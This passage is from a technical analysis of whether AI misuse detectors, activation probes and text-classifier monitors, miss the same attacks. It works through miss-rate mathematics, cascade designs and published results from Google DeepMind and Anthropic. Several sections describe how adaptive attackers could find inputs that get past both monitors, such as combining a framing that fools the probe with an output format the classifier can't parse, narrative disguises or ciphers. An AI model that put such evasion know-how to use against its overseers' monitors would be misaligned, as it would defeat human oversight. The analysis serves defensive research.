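| Narrative disguises | 42.46% | 20.65% | 8.8% | 0 to 20.65% |

A large gap between two miss rates guarantees that the detector with fewer misses catches some of the cases the other misses. The probe apparently missed 68 of the multi-turn attacks and Flash missed 35, so Flash must have caught at least 33 of the attacks the probe missed. The probe may not have caught any that Flash missed, since all 35 could be among the probe's 68.

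When one detector misses almost everything, the joint miss rate can only fall in a narrow range, so we learn very little from it about whether the two detectors tend to miss the same cases. The linear probe that averages its token scores missed 99.13% of the very long attacks, and Flash missed 6.06%. The probe caught only about two attacks, so it must have missed nearly all the attacks that Flash missed. The joint miss rate must therefore be between 5.19% and 6.06%. Independence predicts 6.01%, but any two detectors with these miss rates would come about as close to that prediction.

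The same reasoning applies to false alarms. On the harmless multi-turn conversations, the selected probe flagged 11.48% and Flash flagged 19.67%. A company that blocks on either detector's flag would block between 19.67% and 31.15% of these conversations, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. Ideally, the detectors would miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless conversations. If their errors were independent, they would often miss different attacks, but together they would flag 28.9% of harmless conversations, which is close to the maximum.

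### Why programs written separately still fail together

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. To protect critical systems, they had separate teams write the same program and ran the versions side by side, a method called N-version programming. An Airbus control system and Swedish railway signals each used a pair of such programs. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

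Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that estimate is usually too optimistic, even when the teams never communicate. They defined the difficulty $\theta(x)$ of an input $x$ as the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For one particular input, two separately written programs both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs $X$ that the programs might receive gives

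$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big)$$

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates, which is how often both programs would fail if they failed independently. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. If difficulty varies, an input that one program fails on is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

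The effect can be very large. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs, one of which is easy and makes up 99% of use. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

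In that model, both teams work in the same way and therefore find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The result becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)\big)$$

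The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if each method does well where the other does badly. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independence predicts, which using different methods can achieve, at least in theory.

An activation probe and a text classifier are a natural example of two methods. The formula averages over many programs written with each method, so applying it to detectors requires many versions of each. Littlewood and colleagues consider difficulty nearly impossible to estimate for real software, because few projects can pay for dozens of versions. Probes take so little computation to train that Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of every design. The share of those versions that miss a given attack would directly estimate its difficulty for that design, but the team hasn't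 published results for individual attacks.

### What happened with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports a direct test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every version on the same million randomly generated inputs and checked the answers against another program they had tested extensively.

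Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Judging from the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report, there would have been only about 126 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The overlap varied greatly between pairs. Program 6 failed 1,149 times and program 22 failed 9,656 times. They failed together on 15 inputs, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent. Programs 8 and 20, which came from different universities, failed 323 and 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would almost never have failed together. But program 20 failed on all 323 inputs that program 8 failed on, the most overlap possible.

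Some of the shared failures came from subtle mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can compute the angle they form, which is 0° or 180° if they do. More than one student forgot the 180° case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures were on inputs where the first version also failed.

Knight and Leveson note that their result might not hold for other programs. Redundancy still helped when they combined the versions into groups of three that decided by majority vote. According to Littlewood and colleagues, these groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. A second detector can likewise be well worth having even if its misses overlap heavily with those of the first, but multiplying the two miss rates would then not give a reliable estimate of how often both miss.

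Fixing known failures can also change how much the detectors' misses overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. The same could happen to detectors if a company updates both whenever it discovers a new attack. Each would miss fewer attacks, but most of the attacks it still missed might be hard for both.

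### Which kinds of attack are hard for both

Differences between kinds of attack supply part of the covariance. Let kind $g$ make up a share $w_g$ of all attacks, and let the detectors' miss rates on it be $m_{1g}$ and $m_{2g}$. The joint miss rate is then

$$j = m_1 m_2 + \sum_g w_g (m_{1g} - m_1)(m_{2g} - m_2) + \sum_g w_g c_g$$

The first sum is the covariance of the two detectors' miss rates across kinds of attack. It is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same kinds. In the second sum, $c_g$ is the rate at which both detectors miss the same attack within a kind, minus the product $m_{1g} m_{2g}$. Each detector's miss rate on each kind is enough to calculate the first sum, but the second requires knowing which individual attacks each detector missed.

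Suppose there are three kinds of attack, and the detectors fail independently within each.

| Kind | Share of attacks | Missed by probe | Missed by text classifier | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| B | 45% | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| All | 100% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 12.2% |

If the detectors missed attacks independently, both would miss 26.8% of them, the product of the overall miss rates. The actual share is less than half that. On kinds A and B, each detector catches most of the attacks the other misses. From the overall rates alone, the company might overlook the problem with kind C, which makes up only a tenth of the attacks but accounts for two thirds of the joint misses. On kind C, the second detector catches only one in ten of the attacks that the first one missed.

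The Google DeepMind results allow the same calculation for real detectors, except for the overlap within each kind. With the five attack sets weighted equally, the selected probe misses 16.5% on average and Flash misses 11.5%, which gives a product of 1.9%. Multiplying the miss rates within each set and then averaging gives 2.7%, about 40% more. The covariance between kinds is therefore positive, although the probe's miss rates vary much more than Flash's. Both detectors do worst on narrative disguises and second worst on multi-turn attacks, and their miss rates correlate at 0.98 across the five sets.

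Five sets are too few to say much about attacks in general, and the equal weights are arbitrary. Still, in these figures, narrative disguises raise both detectors' miss rates, the probe's far more than Flash's, so both detectors are weaker at the same time.

The linear probe that averages token scores gives the opposite result. It does worst on the very long attacks, where Flash does best. The same calculation gives a joint miss rate of 6.3%, slightly below the 6.8% that independence across all attacks would predict. By this measure, it complements Flash better than the selected probe does. But it misses 59% of attacks, and the company would let through more than twice as many with this probe as with the selected one, at least if misses are independent within each set.

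### Anthropic's comparison of scores

Cunningham and colleagues came closer to measuring overlap by scoring their roughly 7,000 human attacks with the probe and both exchange classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on a smaller model. For each pair of detectors, the group calculated the Spearman rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of exchanges. Each detector ranks all the exchanges by score, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of exchange $i$. The correlation is 1 if both detectors put the exchanges in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

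The probe correlated less with the Haiku classifier than the two text classifiers did with each other. The group concludes from this that a probe and a text classifier "make more independent errors" than two text classifiers do. It plots the correlations in a bar chart but doesn't state their values in the text.

The group also combined the detectors in ensembles, by taking a weighted average of two scores:

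$$z_{\text{ensemble}} = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

The scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ are logits, which the logistic function turns into probabilities. The ensemble of the probe and the Haiku classifier let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either detector alone. Adding the smaller text classifier to the Haiku classifier helped only modestly, though it takes much more computation than adding the probe. All the detectors and ensembles refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so the difference can't come from refusing more of them.

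### Why a low correlation doesn't count shared misses

A rank correlation is computed over all the attacks, but few of them are misses. The group's best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, or about 100 if that is a share of all 7,000 exchanges. The correlation therefore depends mostly on the order of the thousands of attacks that the probe catches.

Suppose two detectors each score 1,000 attacks and each misses the ten it scores lowest. If they miss the same ten but rank the other 990 in unrelated orders, the correlation between their rankings is only about 0.03, even though they share every miss. Their joint miss rate is 1%, compared with the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent. If their rankings are instead identical except that each detector's lowest ten are the other's next ten, the correlation is above 0.999, but they share no misses.

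Those cases are extreme, and in practice detectors with a low correlation probably share fewer misses. The ensemble results make that more plausible, because the ensembles improve by letting fewer attacks through. But an ensemble can also catch an attack that both of its detectors miss, or miss one that a single detector would have caught.

Suppose each detector's scores for harmless conversations are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1% of them. If the two detectors' scores for harmless conversations are unrelated, their average varies less, so an ensemble that averages them can use a threshold of 2.19 for the same false-positive rate. An attack that scores 2.5 on both detectors gets past each one, but the ensemble flags it. An attack that scores 3.5 on one and 0 on the other averages 1.75, so the ensemble misses it, although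 one detector alone would have flagged it.

If the scores for harmless conversations had a correlation of 0.8, the ensemble would need a threshold of 2.93 and would miss the first attack too. An ensemble can therefore improve because its detectors raise false alarms on different harmless conversations, which allows a lower threshold. Cunningham and colleagues measured correlations only on attacks, so their results don't separate this effect from the effect of the detectors missing different attacks.

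The group chose the weight $\alpha$ for each pair by minimizing successful attacks on the test set itself, which usually makes results look too good. Here it probably matters little, because they tuned only one number per pair and equal weights did almost as well for the ensemble of the probe and the Haiku classifier.

Other features of the test make it harder to say why the correlation was lower:

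- The two text classifiers are both fine-tuned Claude models that learned from the same kind of data. Two text classifiers from different companies might correlate as weakly as the probe and the Haiku classifier do.
- The human attackers had presumably worked against systems guarded by text classifiers. Attacks of that kind could be unusually hard for text classifiers, and would then give a probe more of their misses to catch.
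- At the shared threshold, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. It may have caught some extra attacks just because they sounded scientific.

The test also provides little evidence about distribution shift. The group cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens and reported one correlation per pair for all the attacks together. That correlation wouldn't show whether the probe and the Haiku classifier miss different attacks in English but the same ones in Amharic, or differ on short conversations but agree on long ones.

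### Why a cascade depends on its first stage

In both companies' cascades, a probe decides what the text classifier will see. Google DeepMind's version compares the probe's score $s$ with two thresholds. At or below $\tau_1$, the cascade accepts the prompt as harmless. At or above $\tau_2$, it flags the prompt as an attack. Only prompts between the two go to a Gemini model, which makes the decision. The cascade's miss rate is therefore

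$$P(s \le \tau_1) + P(\tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \text{ and the text classifier misses})$$

with both probabilities calculated over attacks. A better text classifier can reduce only the second term. If the probe gives an attack a score at or below $\tau_1$, the text classifier never receives it, so it makes no difference whether the text classifier would have caught it.

Suppose the probe scores ten of 100 attacks below $\tau_1$, and the text classifier would have caught nine of those ten. The cascade lets all ten through because it never runs the classifier on them, so it doesn't help the company here that the detectors miss different cases.

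The remedy is to set $\tau_1$ low enough that few attacks fall below it. In a month-long trial of Anthropic's production system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, while the whole system refused 0.05%, a ratio of about 110 to 1. A probe can miss an attack at a strict refusal threshold but still send it on at a looser one, so its published miss rate overstates how many attacks a cascade would miss.

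A loose threshold helps much less if a new kind of input makes the probe's scores for attacks similar to its scores for normal traffic. If the two had the same distribution, a probe that sent 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier would also send 5.5% of those attacks, and even a perfect classifier could catch no more than 5.5% of them. The linear probe that averages its token scores comes close to this on very long prompts.

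In Anthropic's cascade, the text classifier doesn't overrule the probe, because the final score combines both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A low probe score can therefore still cause a miss after the probe has passed the exchange on. If the final threshold were zero, an exchange with a probe score of −2 would need a text classifier score above 2.44 for the system to refuse it. Any ensemble has this trade-off, and the weighting also lets a high probe score make up for a weak score from the text classifier.

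### How the two companies' cascades performed

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their selected probe and Flash had a lower combined error than either detector alone. The cascade could match Flash at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Its error was lowest when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and sending more raised the error again. If that rise is real, Flash misclassified some prompts that the probe had classified correctly and with confidence, so the two detectors' errors can't all have been the same.

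However, the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the group drew the curves by trying many thresholds on the test data. The combined error also includes false alarms, and the published totals fit a weighting in which these make up about half of Flash's 2.04% error. The probe could therefore have lowered the cascade's error below Flash's by clearing harmless prompts that Flash would have flagged, without catching any more attacks.

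Kramár and colleagues also write that a cascade can have a lower miss rate than the language model alone. That would be more informative, because it would mean that the probe catches some of the attacks Flash misses. A cascade misses fewer attacks than Flash only if the attacks that the probe confidently flags and Flash misses outnumber those that the probe dismisses and Flash would catch. But the chart they cite for this claim shows only the combined error, not the miss rate.

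Cunningham and colleagues compared their cascade with running the Haiku classifier on everything. The cascade let through fewer attacks and used about a hundredth of the computation. So the probe can't have dismissed many of these attacks that the Haiku classifier would have caught, or the losses would have outweighed the benefit of combining the scores. The comparison used the same 7,000 exchanges, so it has the same limits on length and on what it can show about particular shifts.

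The group also had people attack the production system. The table compares it with two earlier systems built only from exchange classifiers.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
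| Probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe has the lowest rate, but a single vulnerability is very little evidence. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, attackers would have found no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. It also refused slightly more of its production traffic, which could account for some of any real difference. The saving in computation is much better established. The system with the probe needed about an eighth as much as the cascade.

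### When attackers look for shared misses

A joint miss rate applies to a particular mix of attacks, and attackers can change the mix. In the example with three kinds of attack, the joint miss rate was 12.2%. If attackers discover that kind C works and stop using the other two, the rate rises to 81%, even though neither detector has become worse at judging any kind of attack. The company's earlier measurements were correct for the attacks it tested.

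Even without learning anything from failed attempts, an attacker can simply keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance $j$ of getting past both detectors, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-j)^k$$

With a joint miss rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Lowering the rate to 0.01% cuts that chance to about 10%, but 10,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Lower overlap slows the attacker, which gives the company more time to notice a user whose attempts it keeps blocking.

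Attackers who do learn from their failures can evade both detectors faster, for example by working on each one separately. An attacker might find a framing that the probe scores low and an output format that the text classifier can't interpret, then use both in one prompt. Such prompts would be rare in a collection of attacks aimed at a single detector, so the measured overlap could be low even though a determined attacker can still find inputs that both detectors miss. The two tricks won't always work together, because changing the output format may also change the activations that the probe reads.

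The correlation test used a fixed set of 7,000 exchanges, whose writers received no feedback from the combination of probe and text classifier. The Google DeepMind narrative attacks were fixed too. Kramár and colleagues had first tried having a model repeatedly revise its attack in response to feedback, but found this no better than rewriting each attack once. They conclude that their techniques, including cascades, don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

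Anthropic's test of its production system is closer to a search for inputs that both detectors miss, because the attackers faced the probe and the text classifier together and could adapt after a refusal. None of them found a method that worked on all eight target questions. That is encouraging, but the payments and time available limited the search. For the earlier cascade of two text classifiers, attackers in the same paid program also found no method that obtained fully detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the program later found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

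The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the probe failed to pass the attack to the text classifier, or passed it on but the combined score was too low. In the first case, the text classifier might have caught the attack if it had received it. In the second, the text classifier's score was not high enough to change the result.

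## Do gaps in training data explain the failures?

Training on long prompts cut one probe's miss rate on them from 88% to about 1%. If missing examples caused most failures, a company could fix both of its detectors by collecting more varied data, and the two would then be less likely to miss different attacks. But if they miss different attacks because activations and text carry different information, new data won't remove the difference, and a second detector will stay useful even when the first is well trained.

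Three explanations make different predictions about new data:

- The detectors read different information. One has access to something that the other lacks, such as the meaning of a cipher that only the monitored model can decode.
- The detectors share a gap. Neither has trained on inputs of this kind, so both do badly.
- The detectors have separate gaps. The probe's training data leaves out one kind of attack, and the text classifier's leaves out another.

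Suppose a probe misses 40 of 100 multi-turn attacks, a text classifier misses 20, and 15 attacks get past both. The company then trains both detectors on the same new set of multi-turn conversations and resets the thresholds to keep the false-positive rates unchanged. The numbers below are invented to show the kind of result to expect under each explanation.

| | Missed by probe | Missed by text classifier | Missed by both |
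|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| After, if the probe's activations lack the information | 36 | 5 | 4 |
| After, if both lacked examples | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| After, if only the probe lacked examples | 6 | 19 | 4 |

Joint misses fall in all three cases, because a large improvement in either detector is enough to reduce them. A fall in joint misses therefore doesn't show that the detectors shared a gap. The company also needs each detector's own miss rate before and after the new training.

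More than one explanation can be true, but they all leave out the probe's design. On long prompts, replacing a mean with a moving average removed nearly all of a linear probe's misses without any new training data.

### Did the probe fail on the attacks its training left out?

The selected probe from Kramár and colleagues doesn't do worst on the kinds of attack that are absent from its training data. This suggests that missing examples aren't the main problem.

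| Kind of attack | Training examples | Missed by selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,928 | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn | 41 | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks | None | 2.41% |
| Very long | None | 3.03% |
| Narrative disguises | None | 42.46% |

The probe was trained only on short attacks, yet it missed fewer known jailbreaks and very long attacks than short ones. A gap in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee failure, though it may well have contributed to the poor result on narrative disguises.

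The harmless prompts give similar evidence. The group trained the probe on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested it on traffic from another. They also chose the threshold using only prompts unrelated to coding, then tested it only on coding prompts. The probe still flagged just 0.7% of them.

Training a probe on one kind of attack may slightly improve its detection of others. When the group added long prompts to the attention probe's training data, the probe's miss rate on narrative disguises fell from 43.39% to 35.50%, but its miss rate on known jailbreaks rose from 2.40% to 3.33%. These changes are small compared with the improvement on long prompts, and differences between training runs could account for some of them.

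Gaps in the validation data matter as well. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe design on the same data, then used validation data to choose one. The version that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they chose. So probes trained on the same examples can differ in how well they handle unfamiliar inputs, and a developer without validation examples of those inputs can't tell which probe to choose. The group suspects that a better mix of validation data would help.

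### Why gaps in pretraining can't explain the difference from Flash

The selected probe and the Flash classifier both depend on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model learned too little about some technique in pretraining, both detectors could miss attacks that use it. But a shared gap can't by itself explain why the Flash classifier catches many narrative disguises that the probe misses.

The probe and the prompted classifier, Flash, can't have lacked the same task-specific training examples either, because Flash had no training set for this task. The probe may have needed training examples of stories even though Flash didn't. Or the probe may have lacked information, because only Flash is instructed to look for attacks. Adding stories to the probe's training data would help separate these possibilities, but the group didn't try it.

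A classifier that reads the text with an instruction can still do poorly on stories. Flash Lite received the same text and instruction as Flash but missed 41.76% of the narrative disguises, about twice as many as Flash and almost exactly as many as the selected probe. A gap of that size can therefore occur between two classifiers that both read text.

### When both detectors learn from the same examples

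Cunningham and colleagues came closer to giving both detectors the same data. They trained their probe on about a quarter of the exchanges they had used for the text classifiers, and adding more didn't improve its accuracy. Different gaps in the training data are therefore unlikely to explain the probe's weaker correlation with the Haiku classifier.

The result fits the idea that the detectors use different information. The group also varied how many layers the probe read, and the probe missed more attacks whenever it read fewer layers. The training exchanges were the same, so the additional layers must have supplied something useful, though they also gave the probe more weights to adjust.

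However, the detectors differ in how they learn as well as in what they read, since only the text classifier's training changes a language model's weights. If detecting a kind of attack requires a more complicated rule than a linear probe can express, the text classifier might learn that rule from examples that don't improve the probe. This could explain why more data didn't help the probe, and it would also make the two detectors' scores differ.

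McKenzie and colleagues trained all their detectors of high-stakes conversations on the same data. The probes beat a text classifier built on one base model and lost to one built on another. If the results depended only on whether activations or text contained more useful information, the probes should have won both comparisons or lost both.

The best evidence for a shared gap in training data comes from Schwarz's comparison of probes with simple word-based text detectors. Both did badly on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests until they were trained on such pairs, which also removed most of the difference between the two methods. But a detector that only counts words is a poor substitute for a fine-tuned language model, and Schwarz didn't count the inputs that both methods missed.

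### How shared labels can create a shared blind spot

Suppose a language model labels the training data for both detectors and always marks requests to delete a company's backups as harmless if the user calls the deletion a storage cleanup. Both detectors will probably learn to let those requests through. They may still rely on different clues for other attacks and miss different ones.

Let $s$ be the share of attacks in this blind spot, and let $a$ and $b$ be the detectors' miss rates on all other attacks. If their misses outside the blind spot are independent, the joint miss rate is

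$$j = s + (1-s)ab$$

If $s$ is 1% and $a$ and $b$ are both 4%, each detector misses about 5% of all attacks. If all their misses were independent, about 0.25% of attacks would get past both. Instead, about 1.2% do, nearly five times as many, and 86% of these joint misses come from the blind spot. Yet the detectors' scores on the other 99% of attacks could be almost unrelated. Scores can therefore have a low correlation, like the one Cunningham and colleagues found, even when shared labels cause most of the joint misses.

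The blind spot is hard to find if the same model also labels the test data. Each storage-cleanup attack is then labeled harmless, and detectors that miss it are scored as correct. The main test from Alfano and colleagues has this limit. They labeled all their sessions with one procedure, so the test can't reveal attacks that the procedure always misses.

Labeling errors can also make detectors look less independent than they are. If a harmless prompt in a test set is mislabeled as an attack, two good detectors will both let it through, and that will count as a joint miss. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labeling errors explain some of the poor results on their data.

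A detector doesn't necessarily copy all the mistakes in its labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger language models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. They looked at the test questions that the smaller model got wrong but the larger model got right when trained on correct labels. When trained on the smaller model's labels instead, the larger model still got 71.9% of these questions right, apparently because its existing knowledge overrode many of the mistakes.

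Random labeling mistakes should be easier to override than consistent ones, because correct labels on similar examples outnumber the random mistakes. If every storage-cleanup request has the wrong label, the training data contains nothing to correct the mistake. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether their probe's correlation with the text classifiers changed when they trained it on another classifier's scores instead of the original synthetic labels.

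### More data, or more kinds of data?

Anthropic's probe stopped improving once it had a quarter of the available training data. Alfano and colleagues trained their Iris Cyber Probe on sets of conversations ranging from 10 labeled chunks to 1,041,072, and its accuracy was still rising at the largest size. The difference may come from the probes, since Anthropic's is linear and the Iris Cyber Probe has a small neural network and a memory. The tasks and the variety of the data also differ.

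The test conversations for that curve came from the same sources as the training conversations, so the curve shows the benefit of more examples of familiar kinds, which may differ from the benefit of covering a new kind. The group's comparison between purely synthetic training data and a mix with deployment and vendor sessions is more informative about coverage. The two training sets were similar in size, and the group repeated the comparison with two other probe designs. The scores are AUROCs restricted to low false-positive rates.

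| Probe | Synthetic test, synthetic training | Synthetic test, mixed training | Deployment and vendor test, synthetic training | Deployment and vendor test, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.698 | 0.836 |
| Probe without memory | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.774 |
| Attention probe | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.625 | 0.713 |

All three probe designs did badly on deployment and vendor sessions when trained on synthetic sessions, and improved by about 0.09 to 0.14 when trained on the mixed set. This is strong evidence that the probes shared a gap in their training data. A text classifier fine-tuned on the synthetic sessions might have the same gap, but the group didn't train one.

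Which model produced the training sessions made a smaller difference. All the probes read Beam's activations, even when another model had written the text. On Beam's sessions, a probe trained on DeepSeek V4.1's sessions scored 0.897, compared with 0.926 for a probe trained on Beam's. A probe trained on Beam's sessions showed no such loss on DeepSeek's. A company that trains a probe on another model's conversations may lose some accuracy on its own model's replies.

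Some of the difficulty also remained after coverage improved. Deployment sessions were the largest source of training conversations for the full Iris probe, at 53%. At the 1% setting, the probe detected only 72.7% of harmful deployment sessions, compared with 92.1% of harmful synthetic ones. It also flagged a larger share of harmless deployment sessions than of harmless synthetic ones, so changing the threshold would not fix both problems. Deployment sessions may be more varied or more ambiguous, or their labels may contain more mistakes.

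Training a probe on sparse autoencoder features instead of ordinary activations can also help or hurt transfer. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that, in a system that detects personal information, probes on sparse autoencoder features transferred from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Fomin found the opposite for malicious prompts. On datasets left out of training, the AUROC was 0.838 with sparse autoencoder features and 0.912 with ordinary activations.

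### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Most text classifiers are language models, and probes read the activations of language models. If different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes, replacing one detector's base model will remove only some of the misses the two detectors share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about seven percentage points more often than otherwise similar models, and models with the same architecture about eight points more often.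 More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

This measure doesn't carry over to misuse detectors. A detector can be wrong about an attack in only one way, by letting it through, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree. Goel and colleagues use a measure that suits detectors better. For yes-or-no decisions, it compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent:

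$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

For detectors with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a joint miss rate of $j$ on a set of attacks, this works out to

$$\kappa = \frac{2(j - m_1m_2)}{m_1 + m_2 - 2m_1m_2}$$

The association between the two detectors' misses is zero when the misses are independent and positive when the detectors share more misses than independence would produce. For Google DeepMind's multi-turn attacks, the published miss rates of the selected probe and Flash are consistent with any value from −0.22 to 0.61.

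Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models using a version of this measure that also accounts for the models' confidence. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason.

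Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested shared difficulty in another way. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair. Kohli grouped the pairs by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. Shuffling keeps any overlap due to this kind of difficulty and removes the rest. It reduced the average correlation between two models' errors from 0.391 to 0.060.

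Human disagreement therefore explained little of the overlap. Some pairs could still be easy for people and hard for language models. The models also shared a bias, and in about half of the wrong answers on the 51 pairs, they called something a contradiction when it wasn't. Similar training data could cause such a bias, but the experiment doesn't identify its source.

Changing the base model makes errors less correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shopping, judges built on the same model family had an average error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. Switching to a new model family also added more independent evidence than giving the same model a new prompt.

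*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and lists overlapping training data as a possible cause. But each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so two models that gave every event a probability of about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had no training data in common. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about shared training data.

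None of these studies includes activation probes. Kim and colleagues point to evidence that different models develop similar internal representations, which might explain why they make similar mistakes. If so, a probe on one company's model could miss the same inputs as a text classifier built from another company's model. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) also found that AI monitors became more alike as they became more competent, and that average correlation barely predicted the benefit of combining them.

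### Which explanation fits which inputs?

The evidence varies widely by kind of input. The ratings below are judgments based on the results so far, because few studies tested both detectors on the same new examples.

| Input | Different information | Shared gap | Separate gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long prompts | Weak: a new aggregation rule fixed most probe misses | Weak: Flash did well with no task training | Strong for the attention probe, which improved with long examples |
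| Multi-turn conversations | Possible, but untested with equal training | Possible: every prompted Gemini model also missed more of these than of short attacks | Moderate: the probes had only 41 training attacks |
| Rare languages | Weak: the best probes and text classifiers lose similar amounts | Strong: all base models have little pretraining text | Possible: developers' safety data covers different languages |
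| Ciphers | Strong: a plain-text probe works once its model can decode them | Likely if neither model can decode them | Moderate: one probe improved with cipher examples |
| Narrative disguises | Possible: Flash has an instruction and the probe doesn't | Possible: both detectors do worst here | Possible: the probe's training had no stories |
| New kinds of misuse | Strong for tool results that a text classifier can't receive | Strong for harmless requests on dangerous topics | Strong: text classifiers did best on the attacks they were built for |
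| Deployment sessions after synthetic training | Untested | Strong among probes, untested for text classifiers | Untested |

Missing training data explains many of the failures, but no single gap explains them all. Ciphers give the clearest evidence that probes and classifiers use different information. The probe from He and colleagues became far more accurate once the monitored model had learned the ciphers, even though the probe had not changed. A text classifier that had not learned the cipher could not have improved in this way.

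All three explanations remain possible for multi-turn conversations and stories. The selected probe and Flash both did worst on these attacks, so this is where a company most needs to know whether new data would help.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would train two kinds of detector on each of two training sets, making four detectors. One kind would be a probe on an open model's activations, and the other would be a text classifier fine-tuned from the same model, so that both start from the same pretraining. Both would receive the whole exchange.

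The familiar training set would contain short, explicit attacks in English and harmless requests that resemble them. The broad set would have the same size and proportion of attacks, but would replace some examples with long prompts, multi-turn conversations, translations, ciphers and stories. It would include harmless examples of each kind, because otherwise the detectors could learn to flag every cipher. The test attacks should come from different sources than the training attacks, and people should check the test labels.

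The researchers would then set every detector's threshold to flag, say, 1% of the harmless cases of each kind, using separate cases for setting thresholds and for testing. For every attack, they would record which of the four detectors missed it. Let $m^P_x$ be the miss rate of the probe trained on set $x$, $m^T_y$ that of the text classifier trained on set $y$, and $j_{xy}$ their joint miss rate. The excess over independence is

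$$e_{xy} = j_{xy} - m^P_x\, m^T_y$$

The researchers would calculate this for each kind of attack and all four pairings of a probe with a text classifier. Several patterns would be informative:

- If production detectors differ because of separate gaps, most of the difference should disappear once both train on the same set, even the familiar one.
- If the detectors share a gap, both should miss many attacks after familiar training and far fewer after broad training. The excess should shrink as well.
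- If one detector lacks information, it should keep missing attacks that the other learns to catch, even as the researchers add more examples.
- If the excess stays high after broad training, the detectors share some other weakness, such as gaps in pretraining or attacks that are hard for any detector.

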